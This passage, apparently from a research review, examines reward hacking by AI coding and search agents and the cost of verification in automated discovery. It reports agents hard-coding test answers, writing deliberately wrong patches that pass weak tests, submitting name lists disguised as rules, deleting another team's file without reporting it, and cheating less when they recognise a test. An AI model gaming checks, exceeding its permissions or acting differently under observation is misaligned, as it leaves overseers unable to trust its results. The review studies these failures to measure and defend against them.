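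Some agents cheated when writing these programs. One that had to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines built around a table of the test inputs and their answers. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but didn't share data.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking because the written specification already requires every combination in the hidden suite. They also checked that a reference program passes both suites. This shows that the hidden tests are fair, but a programmer can fail them without having gamed the visible ones. If each feature has a flaw that shows up in 10% of the ways it can be used, and a hidden test needs five features to work together, then 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of hidden tests will fail. An agent that isn't trying to game the tests could therefore have a gap as large as many in the experiment.

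More search did not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of directing it:

- AIDE branches out from the highest-scoring program so far.
- Linear keeps revising the latest program.
- Autoresearch also revises one program but always retains the best version by visible score.

With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, AIDE gave the best hidden results and Autoresearch gave the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, AIDE gave the largest gap. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps, which grew in the later steps. The typical gap stayed flatter under Autoresearch but never reached zero. Search strategy evidently matters, but these results don't show which one to use with a new agent.

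### Weak tests and what models learn from them

A search produces more false successes when the tests are weaker. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that developers had screened for quality. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, wrote patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass. A task counted as hackable if the project's own tests accepted at least one of these patches, and 14 of 49 tasks (about 29%) did. The model's first attempts succeeded on nine of them. It succeeded on the other five in two further rounds, in which it could read the logs of its failures. The model fees for the whole audit were about $6.

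The 28.5% measures how many tasks had exploitable tests, not how often any model cheats. With 49 tasks, the true share could plausibly lie between about 18% and 42%. A stronger attacker might break more tasks, but the figure could also be too high, because Rajan's criterion for a successful exploit includes no second test to confirm that an accepted patch is wrong. All 14 hackable tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rate may reflect those projects more than test suites in general. A smaller audit of R2E-Gym, which supplies training tasks for coding models, found four hackable tasks among 16 usable ones.

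Rajan then looked at whether weak tests inflate published results. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models solved 14 percentage points more of the hackable tasks than of the robust ones, after adjusting for human developers' difficulty ratings. The difference was positive for 123 submissions. But all the submissions attempted the same tasks, and 14 points on 14 tasks is about two tasks. If two of those tasks happened to be easier than their ratings, nearly every model would benefit. The reported margin of error, from 11.8 to 16.5 points, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the submissions were independent. Even a real difference would not imply deliberate cheating, because weak tests also accept honest mistakes.

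Automatically strengthening the test suites introduced new errors. A language model wrote new tests for 11 weak tasks, and 65 of the 105 tests rejected the project's own correct patch. One test required a function to do the opposite of what was documented. A second model, used as a judge, had approved many of the faulty tests because it read them without running them. After Rajan ran every new test on the correct patch first and asked for replacements, nine of the 11 tasks met the audit's standard.

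Weak verifiers do more lasting harm when they are used to train a model, as R2E-Gym's tasks are meant to be. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from a verifier that checks answers but not the reasoning behind them. They used logic puzzles in which the model is given descriptions of trains and their cars, and told which trains go east and which go west. It must find a short rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A verifier that only applies the rule to the given trains will also accept a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east", which gets every label right without explaining the difference.

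Helff and colleagues detect such lists by giving every train and car a new name, keeping the colours and other properties, and applying the model's answer again. A real rule still works, while a list fails because it refers to the old names. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. Bérczi's random relabelling of combinatorial problems uses the same principle, and neither check requires knowing what the exploit looks like.

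Models that had not trained on verifier rewards, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced no shortcuts. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, an open model, had trained on them, and both produced shortcuts. Most appeared on hard puzzles, with 458 in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5-mini produced none at the low setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

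Some of the shortcuts were written as rules. One GPT-5 answer classified a train as eastbound if it had any of the specific cars on a list. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to hide what it was doing. A simpler reading is that the task required a rule and a list of cars was the easiest one to write.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many ways, so comparing model families can't isolate the effect of training. To isolate that effect, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model with the same procedure and changed only the verifier. A gap between the original and renamed scores opened midway through training and kept growing with the verifier that checks labels, but stayed near zero with the one that checks the renamed puzzle. The evidence comes from one kind of puzzle and from models that are now more than a year old. But the tested models gave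 a single answer to each puzzle, without search or verifier feedback, so the behavior evidently persisted after the training that produced it.

### Whether stronger models hack more

These rates can't be put on one scale, because each counts something different:

| Source | What counts | Can an honest mistake count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | An optimisation that gains on visible evaluations and not on hidden ones | Yes |
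| Zhao and colleagues | The difference between visible and hidden pass rates | Yes |
| Rajan | A task whose tests accept a patch written to be wrong | Not applicable, since it rates tests |
| Helff and colleagues | An answer that fails once the objects have new names | Rarely, since the answer has to depend on individual names |

The last column largely determines how a measure changes as models improve. Better models make fewer honest mistakes, so measures that count those mistakes tend to fall. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong, and Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models. Measures that exclude honest mistakes don't have this tendency.

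In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reviewed the evidence in September for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and concluded that exploits have become more sophisticated but that results are mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. *SpecBench* found less hacking among more capable models. ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the written task so that a model can pass only by cheating, found more, except among Claude models. The coding company Cursor also found more hacking among more capable models, except in the GPT family. It used a model to audit results on one benchmark, and the audit classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes as retrieval of a known solution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had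 run on the same set of software tasks.

Task difficulty helps reconcile these findings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, reading the answer from nearby metadata or tampering with a scoring function. According to Rogero, a key finding was that models may start to hack on harder versions of the tasks even if they behave well on the standard ones.

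This can happen if agents cheat only after an honest attempt fails. An agent that fails on a share f of tasks and cheats on a share h of those failures has a hacking rate of f × h. For example, a weak model with f = 60% and h = 10% hacks on 6% of tasks. A stronger model with f = 20% and h = 25% hacks on only 5%, although it is 2.5 times as likely to cheat after failing. On tasks hard enough that the stronger model also fails 60% of the time, its hacking rate rises to 15%. A benchmark that models have largely mastered will therefore make them look more honest than they would be in a search for something new, where most honest attempts fail.

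### Low cheating rates in the newest models

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report that Cawley (2026) covered on 6 December 2026 in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched that week. Its reward-hacking test gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

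*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, at 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Several of the models with downloadable weights also had high rates.

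"Far less likely" in these results means less likely than other companies' current models. The results compare developers, so they don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models have improved over time, and they don't contradict MIRI's review. They are evidence against any simple rule that more capable models cheat more, since some of the most capable models cheated least often.

Gray Swan's definition is also broader than most search teams need. It includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary on the way. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and filed no report. That is a serious failure in an assistant, but it has little to do with whether a fast kernel or a new packing is genuine.

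An average over 25 scenarios can hide frequent cheating in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario, and never on the rest, would average 0.8%. Even if the risk were spread evenly, 100 independent runs at that rate would include at least one cheat 55% of the time, and 1,000 runs would include about eight. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring run can end up selecting one of these cheats.

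Low rates of cheating may also reflect a model recognising that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports tests of two Claude models in an environment built to tempt them into a shortcut. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34%. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%. The newer model cheated less even without the line, which is some evidence of real improvement, but the line doubled the gap between the models from 23 to 46 percentage points.

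Across a larger set of such environments, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan found the two models about equal. The choice of scenarios evidently changes both the rates and the ranking. peralice ran these experiments over a few days and calls them very tentative.

Anthropic's own tests also found more awareness of testing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema quotes the company's figures for audits that used readings of the models' internal states. Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic published little on how this awareness changes behaviour, so nobody can correct a measured cheating rate for it.

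The most relevant of these trials for automated search is one that peralice ran as a comparison, where the task was to speed up a graph-matching program and the scoring harness had known flaws. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program the harness measured, and tuned its code to the evaluation data. By peralice's tentative estimate, Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, despite its much lower rate in environments built as traps.

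## When checking uses up the budget

Most defences against false successes make each check slower. After CUDA-L1 made its timing harder to game, for example, one GPU could test only 48 kernels a day. At that rate, a search can run out of budget before it has tried enough candidates.

### What a budget buys

Let g be the cost of generating one candidate, v the cost of checking it and B the total budget, all in the same unit, such as GPU-hours or dollars. If the system checks everything it generates, it can try about

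N = B / (g + v)

candidates. Avestimehr and colleagues add this formula to their NOVA model in an appendix on verification costs. The number of new discoveries in a round is proportional to N, so anything that doubles g + v halves the discoveries.

When v is much larger than g, N is close to B/v, and faster generation hardly increases it. Suppose a check takes ten GPU-hours and writing a candidate takes 0.1. If generation took no time, the same budget would cover 1% more candidates, while halving the checking time would nearly double the number.

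Slow checks also make it worth generating candidates more carefully. If the system in this example spent a full GPU-hour generating each candidate instead of 0.1, it would try only 8% fewer of them. It would find at least as many correct candidates if the extra effort raised the share that are correct from 1% to 1.1%. If checks used no compute, that share would have to rise to 10%.

Some systems generate many candidates and check only the most promising ones. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that no general formula then gives the best split of the budget between generating and checking, because the best split depends on how well the system can guess which candidates are good.

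The formula counts total work, which can differ greatly from calendar time. A team with enough machines can check many candidates at once, but an evolutionary search needs the results of one round to choose parents for the next. If each check takes four days, 60 rounds take at least 240 days, however many machines the team has.

### Checks that take milliseconds and checks that take days

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares checking times for two mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve worked on and three engineering problems. The last column of this table shows how many checks can be run one after another in 1,000 hours.

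| Problem | What the check does | Time per check | Checks in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 matrices with fewer multiplications | Expands the scheme and compares it exactly with the target | 0.7 milliseconds | 5 billion |
| Fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions | Tests the distance between every pair of 593 points | 0.62 seconds | 5.8 million |
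| Designing a tiny cavity that traps light | Runs one three-dimensional simulation on 16 processor cores | About 10 hours | 100 |
| Controlling congestion in a data centre | Simulates five seconds of traffic among 6,144 computers | 11 to 27 hours | 37 to 90 |
| Charging a battery in ten minutes without shortening its life | Charges and discharges a real cell 100 times, or until it fails | About 4 days | 10 |

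The contrast is real but somewhat overstated, because the two short times are for checking a finished result. AlphaEvolve's candidates are often programs that search for such a result, and running one can take far longer than checking its output. In the work on the matrix multiplication exponent, each program ran for about five hours.

The three long times are for full-scale tests. Liu and colleagues used less demanding ones to try out Janus, which uses quick approximate verifiers to choose which candidates get a slow check. They simulated the batteries instead of cycling real cells, and they simulated light in two dimensions instead of three. Such substitutions make a search practical, but a battery design that does well in simulation may still fail in a real cell.

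### Where the time and money went

Few teams report how much of their budget went to checking. One of the clearer accounts is *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, by Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues at Nvidia (2026). They used GPT-5.5 to evolve two algorithms for radio receivers. The verifier simulated transmissions, counted how often the receiver failed to decode a block of data, and timed the code. Each task took about four days on 16 GPUs (roughly 1,500 GPU-hours) and cost about $2,500 in model fees.

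The two searches produced 1,890 and 1,240 working candidates, so each took about 0.8 GPU-hours in one search and 1.2 in the other. That time covered many checks, because agents tested their drafts repeatedly and a tuning stage then tried different settings. Aït Aoudia and colleagues observed that the system spent most of its running time evaluating candidates, but they don't give an exact share.

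The costs may have been split more evenly in money than in time. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, 1,500 GPU-hours cost about $3,000, only a little more than the model fees. At that price, cheaper generation would have cut the bill substantially but barely shortened the four days.

In chip design, the checks can be so slow that a search tries only a few candidates. In *Order Matters*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for better rules for the order in which software places a chip's large blocks. A full placement run for each rule would have been too slow, so their system, OrderPlace, tests each rule with a simpler placement procedure, run from 50 random starting points with a limit of 30 minutes per rule. Even so, it generates only four new rules in each of four rounds. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that stops testing weak candidates early, cites OrderPlace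 as a search that spent most of its time on evaluation.

Sixteen new candidates were enough in this case. After further optimisation, OrderPlace's layouts needed significantly less wiring than those of the strongest earlier method on seven of eight test chips. The search started from nine hand-written rules, and the model saw the code and scores of the best rules before writing each new batch. A search that starts with no good candidates would probably need many more attempts.

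Checking can also take up most of the budget when each check is only a call to a language model. The GEPA system improves an AI program's instructions by having a language model read records of the program's mistakes and rewrite the prompt. A new prompt that does better on a small batch of training questions is then run on a whole validation set. *GEPA* (2025) reports that the system used most of its runs for this validation, which served only to choose among prompts.

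In tests with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the total budget was between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark. The search needed only 79 to 737 runs on training questions to reach the best prompt. Comparing these figures directly would overstate the share of runs used for validation, because the totals include runs made after the search found the best prompt.

A follow-up, *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), tested several variants that used 20 full validations where GEPA used 30. One of the variants had the best result in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark. This suggests that GEPA validated more than it needed to. However, the variants also explored more revisions at once, and several variants have more chances to get the best result than a single method does.

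### When generation costs more

In circle packing, by contrast, a complete check takes a tiny fraction of a second, while a language model takes seconds or minutes to write an edit, so a faster check would save almost no time. Evaluation takes much longer if the candidate is a program that runs its own long search for packings, because the search has to finish before the result can be checked.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports the costs of a search in which generating candidates accounted for most of the spending. An agent wrote algorithms for finding recurring patterns in DNA, tested them quickly on four or five datasets, and ran the promising ones on 15. The project used about 229 million tokens, which would cost a few hundred dollars at standard prices. The server, a single two-core machine, cost $21.

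With checks that use so few resources, the useful savings are in generation. Smith compared an elaborate agent, which wrote hypotheses and predictions and reviewed its errors, with independent attempts by the same model. After 15 evaluated attempts, the agent's best score averaged 0.79, while the best of 15 independent attempts would average 0.85. The agent used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for the independent attempts combined.

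A minimal agent that was given only the problem, the scoring interface and its last attempt reached 0.89. On held-out data, however, the best algorithms from all three approaches scored within 0.004 of one another. The experiment covers one problem and one model, GLM-4.7, so it doesn't show that elaborate agents are wasteful in general. If each of those 15 checks had taken four days, even a small improvement per attempt might have justified the extra tokens.

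### Why accuracy is expensive

Many verifiers average repeated measurements. If each measurement has standard deviation σ, the average of n independent measurements has an error of about σ/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. OrderPlace would need 200 starting points instead of 50 to halve the random error in its scores.

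Rare failures are especially expensive to measure. If a receiver fails on a small share q of blocks, the relative error of the estimate after n simulated blocks is about

1 / √(nq).

The expected number of failures is nq, so precision depends on how many failures the simulation produces. Measuring q to within 5% takes about 400 failures, or 40,000 blocks when the receiver fails 1% of the time and 400,000 when it fails 0.1% of the time. As a search finds better receivers, it has to simulate more blocks to tell them apart.

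Some applications need evidence that a candidate almost never fails. A candidate with a failure rate of q passes n independent trials with a probability of about e^(−nq), so ruling out a rate of q or more with 95% confidence takes about 3/q trials without a failure, as it does for a verifier's false-positive rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 30,000 trials, or about 47,000 if one fails. Running 30,000 trials takes 21 seconds if each takes 0.7 milliseconds, but about 38 years of machine time if each takes 11 hours, as the quickest of the network simulations does.

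More trials reduce only random error. If a simulator misrepresents how a network behaves, the average of many runs settles on the wrong value. Correcting that requires a better model, which is usually slower. In a standard three-dimensional simulation of light, halving the grid spacing creates eight times as many cells and requires twice as many time steps. The work grows about sixteenfold, so a ten-hour check would take almost a week.

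### Spending 1,000 GPU-hours on one verifier

Suppose a team has 1,000 GPU-hours, generating a candidate takes 0.01 hours, and 1% of candidates are correct. The team must choose between a one-hour check that accepts 5% of wrong candidates and a ten-hour check that accepts 0.1%. Both accept every correct candidate.

| | One-hour check | Ten-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 990 | 100 |
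| Correct candidates accepted, on average | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Wrong candidates accepted, on average | 49 | 0.1 |
| Share of accepted candidates that are correct | 17% | 91% |
| Chance of finding no correct candidate | 0.005% | 37% |

The one-hour check almost certainly finds correct candidates, but it leaves them in a group of about 59 without showing which ones are correct. The ten-hour check may not give a result, but the team can mostly trust any result it does give. If a correct candidate adds 1 to the score and a wrong acceptance subtracts c, the one-hour check is the better choice only when c is below about 0.18.

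A check of intermediate length may beat both. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest a simple model in which the false-positive rate b falls as a power of checking time,

b(v) = b₀ (v/v₀)^(−k),

where b₀ is the rate for a check of length v₀. The two checks in the example fit this curve with k ≈ 1.7. If one wrong acceptance cancels out one correct one, the team should maximise correct acceptances minus wrong ones per GPU-hour, which is equivalent to a rule in the NOVA appendix. The best check then takes about 4.6 hours. The budget buys 217 candidates, of which the verifier accepts about 2.2 correct and 0.8 wrong, for a net gain of 1.4. The net gain is 0.9 with the ten-hour check and −39 with the one-hour check.

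Avestimehr and colleagues describe this model as stylised, and it can fail badly when the false positives come from a loophole. A kernel that replaces the timer will pass a ten-hour timing run as easily as a one-hour run. Extra checking time helps only if it is used for a check that can expose the error.

The best checking time also changes as the search goes on, because new discoveries become rarer. Suppose the generator's chance of producing its j-th most likely valid candidate is proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that finding D different valid candidates then takes a number of attempts proportional to D^α, as long as the generator keeps producing valid candidates at a steady rate and the verifier keeps accepting them. With α = 1.5, the system has to make and check about 32 times as many attempts to get ten times as many discoveries.

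Each check may also have to become stricter. In the earlier NOVA example, the share of output that was both new and valid fell to a hundredth of its starting value, and so did the highest tolerable false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate is inversely proportional to checking time (k = 1), each check must take 100 times as long. The search also needs 100 times as many candidates for each discovery, so when checking takes up most of the time, a late discovery takes 10,000 times as long as an early one.

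## Getting more from fewer full checks

The team in the 1,000-hour example doesn't have to choose between its two checks. It can run the one-hour check on every candidate and the ten-hour check only on the survivors, which makes a two-stage evaluation cascade. Of every 100 candidates, about six survive the first stage: the correct one and five of the 99 wrong ones. The average candidate then takes

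0.01 + 1 + 0.0595 × 10 ≈ 1.6 GPU-hours,

so the budget covers about 623 candidates. About six of these are correct, and the cascade accepts all six. The ten-hour check alone would have found one.

The number of wrong acceptances depends on whether the same candidates fool both checks:

| How the errors overlap | Wrong candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|
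| The two checks err independently | 0.03 | 99.5% |
| Everything that fools the ten-hour check also fools the one-hour check | 0.6 | 91% |
| The ten-hour check accepts a fifth of what fooled the one-hour check | 6 | 50% |

The middle row is the worst case if the ten-hour check accepts only 0.1% of wrong candidates. In the last row, the ten-hour check's true false-positive rate must be at least 1%, because a fifth of 5% is 1%. The rate can be that high if a team measured the 0.1% on ordinary mistakes and the search then found a loophole that both checks share, as CacheCraft's search did.

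Putting a quick check before a full one creates no new loophole, because every accepted candidate still has to pass the full check. The quick check can only reject candidates, so its mistakes lose correct ones. In this example, it could reject five out of six correct candidates, and the two checks together would still find slightly more than the ten-hour check alone. Adding a third check that takes two minutes and rejects half of the wrong candidates, independently of the other two checks, would raise the number of correct finds from six to eleven.

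Poudel and colleagues report that about 12% of candidates survived CacheCraft's cascade in a run of 1,500 rounds, and they estimate that the cascade cut the computing work about eightfold. That is roughly 1 divided by 0.12, so the estimate appears to leave out the work done in the early checks. If the first stage takes two-fifths as long as the second, as the sample sizes in their main run suggest, the saving is closer to twofold.

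The stages differ much more in *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a search for new reinforcement learning algorithms. The first stage trains each algorithm once for 50,000 steps, the second twice for 200,000 steps each, and the third three times for a million steps each. The third stage therefore involves 60 times as many steps as the first, and it takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours. A quota limits how many candidates reach the second stage, but the best candidate of each round advances until the quota is used up, even if it looks worse than the current leader. Before reporting a winner, the system reloads it and compares it with the starting program to catch code that silently falls back on the original algorithm.

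### Halving and racing

A cascade needs a pass mark for each stage, and a bad pass mark can let nearly everything through or nothing. Successive halving avoids this by ranking the candidates against one another. Jamieson and Talwalkar's *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes the procedure:

1. Split the budget equally among the rounds, with as many rounds as it takes to halve the field down to one candidate.
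2. In each round, divide that round's share equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Drop the worse half and start the next round.

With 64 candidates and 1,920 test runs, there are six rounds of 320 runs each. Each candidate gets 5 runs in the first round, the 32 survivors get 10 more each, and the two finalists get 160 each in the last round. Each finalist ends up with 315 runs, compared with 30 if the runs had been divided equally among all the candidates. The random error in the finalists' scores is therefore less than a third of what it would have been with equal division.

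Karnin, Koren and Somekh proposed the method in 2013 for scores with random noise. Jamieson and Talwalkar showed that it also works when the scores are not random draws, such as the error of a model that is still training. A team that doesn't know how large a budget it needs can start with a small one and keep doubling it.

Successive halving drops half of the candidates each round, even when they are too close to call. Statistical racing drops candidates only when there is evidence that they are worse. All candidates run on the same test problem, then on another, and after each one a statistical test checks whether some candidates rank lower than chance would explain. Those candidates are dropped, and if there are none, everyone continues. Racing can therefore take few runs when some candidates are clearly worse and many when the candidates are close, which makes the total number of runs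 harder to predict than with successive halving.

### AdaEva

Nguyen and colleagues added variants of both methods, AdaEva-S for halving and AdaEva-R for racing, to existing searches in which language models write optimisation algorithms. The searches covered four kinds of problem: packing items into bins as they arrive, finding short tours through cities, scheduling jobs on machines, and minimising functions without access to their formulas. Each kind had a pool of 25 to 72 training problems, and the usual practice is to run every new algorithm on all of them.

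AdaEva changes only this step. New programs compete with the current population, and results from earlier rounds carry over. It has two variants, halving and racing, which both start by testing each program on five training problems. The halving variant keeps about 80% of the programs in each round and finally tests those that remain on the full pool of problems. The racing variant adds one problem at a time.

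Nguyen and colleagues compared the two with fixed rules that run every program on one problem or on a quarter, half or all of the pool. Every method had the same number of program runs. For city tours that was 6,400, enough for 100 programs on the full pool of 64 problems or 6,400 programs on one problem each. The final test used held-out problems of a different kind or size. For example, programs evolved on random maps of 100 cities had to solve 29 standard maps from a public library.

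The racing variant had the best average rank in eight of 14 combinations of search system, problem and language model, and the second-best in two. (According to the paper's text, it was in the top two in 13, but the table of results shows ten.) Full evaluation, the default, ranked last or second to last in 11 of the 12 combinations without hidden functions. The two AdaEva variants did better largely because they examined 2.5 to 10.1 times as many programs as full evaluation did.

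No fixed number of test problems worked for every task. In bin packing, all training problems ranked an initial sample of programs identically, so one problem was enough to pick the best. The racing variant stopped 93% of bin-packing programs at the first test, and it did worse than simpler rules in one of the two search systems. On the hidden functions, judging each program on a single function gave by far the worst results, because a method that suits a smooth function may fail on one with many valleys. The racing variant used an average of 23 problems per program on the hidden functions, compared with 7 in bin packing.

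Its settings hardly mattered for the first three kinds of problem. On the hidden functions, making the first cut after one problem instead of five lowered quality by 21%, and making it after ten lowered it by 32%. Such large drops in both directions are odd, and much of the difference may be luck, since each setting had only five runs.

Halving adds no loophole, since every survivor has run on the full pool. With racing, a program can join the population after as few as five problems, so a lucky one may become a parent, although later races give it more chances to fail.

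Nguyen and colleagues matched the program runs but not the language model calls, so their comparison also leaves out the cost of the extra calls needed to generate more programs. In the radio-receiver search described earlier, trying five times as many candidates with the same GPU time would have raised the model fees from about $2,500 to about $12,500.

### What early elimination throws away

Halving can drop the best candidate by chance. In the example with 64 candidates, suppose one is better than the rest by half the standard deviation of a single run. After five runs of each candidate, it has about a 13% chance of being in the bottom half, in which case the search drops it. More runs in the first round reduce this risk but leave fewer for the finalists.

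Adding runs to the first round doesn't prevent other losses, which happen because the early test measures something different from the final one. A learning algorithm that starts slowly and overtakes its rivals after 500,000 steps will look poor after 50,000. A program that is excellent on large problems may be mediocre on the small ones that come first. These candidates share a trait, so the search loses a whole kind of solution, and its output doesn't show the loss. Detecting it requires running the full check on a few rejected candidates.

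### Surrogates and the search that outruns them

The early stages described so far are shorter versions of the full check. A surrogate can save much more because it predicts the result without running the check, but its predictions are reliable only for candidates like those it was trained on.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with green fluorescent protein, for which biologists have measured the brightness of many variants. They trained a surrogate on variants close to the natural protein, then used it without retraining to guide a search through more distant ones. As the search moved away from the training data, the surrogate's scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models, but here the true values come from laboratory measurements.

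Retraining can correct the surrogate as results arrive, but slow checks produce few results, all from the region where the search was already concentrated. In Janus, the system that Liu and colleagues built, a language model writes the surrogates as short programs. The model can include knowledge that a dozen data points wouldn't reveal, for example that a network suddenly starts losing packets once its buffers are full. In one test, several kinds of surrogate used data from 12 simulations to predict where this loss begins in eight new settings. The language model's program was off by an average of half a step on the test scale, compared with 2.1 steps for the best conventional surrogate.

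Janus then alternates between four activities:

- It generates candidates from parents that have passed a full evaluation, scores them with the surrogates and puts them in a queue.
- It takes one candidate from the queue at regular intervals and evaluates it fully.
- It evolves the surrogates themselves, and keeps those that rank the best known candidates at the top.
- It refits the surrogates after each batch of full results and scores the queue again.

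The queue isn't ordered by predicted quality alone. A candidate's priority is

w₁ · p · s + w₂ · p · u + w₃ · d,

where s is its predicted score, p the predicted chance that it is valid, u the surrogates' uncertainty about it and d its distance from existing candidates. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance between exploiting the predictions and testing them. Now and then Janus also evaluates a new candidate that no surrogate has ranked, in case all of them share a blind spot.

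Janus discards the prediction once a candidate has left the queue. A program can enter the population or become the new best only with a valid result from the full evaluation. A surrogate that makes a mistake in Janus therefore wastes an evaluation, whereas the same mistake by the frozen surrogate in the protein example misled the search, because that surrogate's scores decided what to build on.

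The baseline was the same search without surrogates, with the same starting program and the same number of full evaluations. Liu and colleagues counted how many evaluations each system needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement, averaging three runs per task:

| Task | Without surrogates | Janus | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 | 55% |
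| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average saving is 59.1%, but the two largest savings come from tasks that the baseline also solved quickly, so they amount to only 12 and 24 evaluations. Janus finished with a better result than the baseline on all five tasks.

Surrogates don't always help. A standard statistical surrogate, which predicted scores from the similarity of the programs' code, did worse than using no surrogate on four of the five tasks. When Liu and colleagues stopped Janus's surrogates from evolving, the final improvement on the optical task fell from 656% to 430%. With a weaker language model, Janus trailed the baseline for much of the battery search and overtook it only towards the end.

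Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per full evaluation as the baseline. Multiplying tokens per evaluation by the number of evaluations in the table gives a rough total for reaching the target. By this estimate, Janus needed fewer tokens than the baseline for the reactor and the perishable goods, about as many for the battery, and nearly four times as many for the optical task. Saving eight evaluations is worth the extra tokens if each evaluation takes ten hours, but probably not if each takes a minute.

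The admission rule protects the search from flaws in its surrogates but not from flaws in its full evaluator, which was itself a simulation in all five tasks.

### Ranking before verifying

Resampling involves a similar choice. A quick score, usually from a reward model, can rank the answers, and the system must then decide how far down the list to verify before generating more. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) derives the best policy for a system that needs one verified answer with as little generation and verification as possible.

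Let generating and scoring an answer cost c, let verifying one cost v, and let h(r) be the chance that an answer with score r passes. If the system knew h and the distribution of scores, it should verify an answer exactly when h(r) exceeds a threshold τ that solves

v · E[max(h(r) − τ, 0)] = τ · c.

The expected total cost is then v/τ. Suppose c = 1 and v = 10, and a tenth of the answers score high and pass 30% of the time, while the rest pass 1% of the time. The equation gives τ = 0.15, so the system should verify only the high-scoring answers, at an expected cost of 67, compared with 282 for verifying every answer.

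In practice, these chances are unknown and vary from question to question. Dughmi and colleagues propose an algorithm, ADAP, that starts with a small budget and roughly doubles it each round. In every round, it generates new answers, adds them to the unverified ones left over, and verifies the highest-scoring ones until one passes. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the ideal policy. This bound is loose, and mainly shows that the ratio between the two costs can't grow without limit.

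In experiments the gap was much smaller. Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP on 27 competition maths problems and 83 programming problems, with an assumed price of 1 per answer and 10 per verification. ADAP cost about three times as much in maths, and four times as much in programming, as the cheapest plan chosen in hindsight for each attempt. The fairest comparison is with a fixed plan, which generates and verifies the same numbers of answers for every problem. The cheapest fixed plan that solved every problem cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP in maths and 5.5 times as much in programming. A fixed plan with ADAP's average budget succeeded in 74% of trials in maths and 88% in programming.

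All of these problems had at least one correct answer among the samples. More than half of the maths problems had no correct answer, and on those ADAP would keep doubling its budget, so in practice it needs a cap on that budget.

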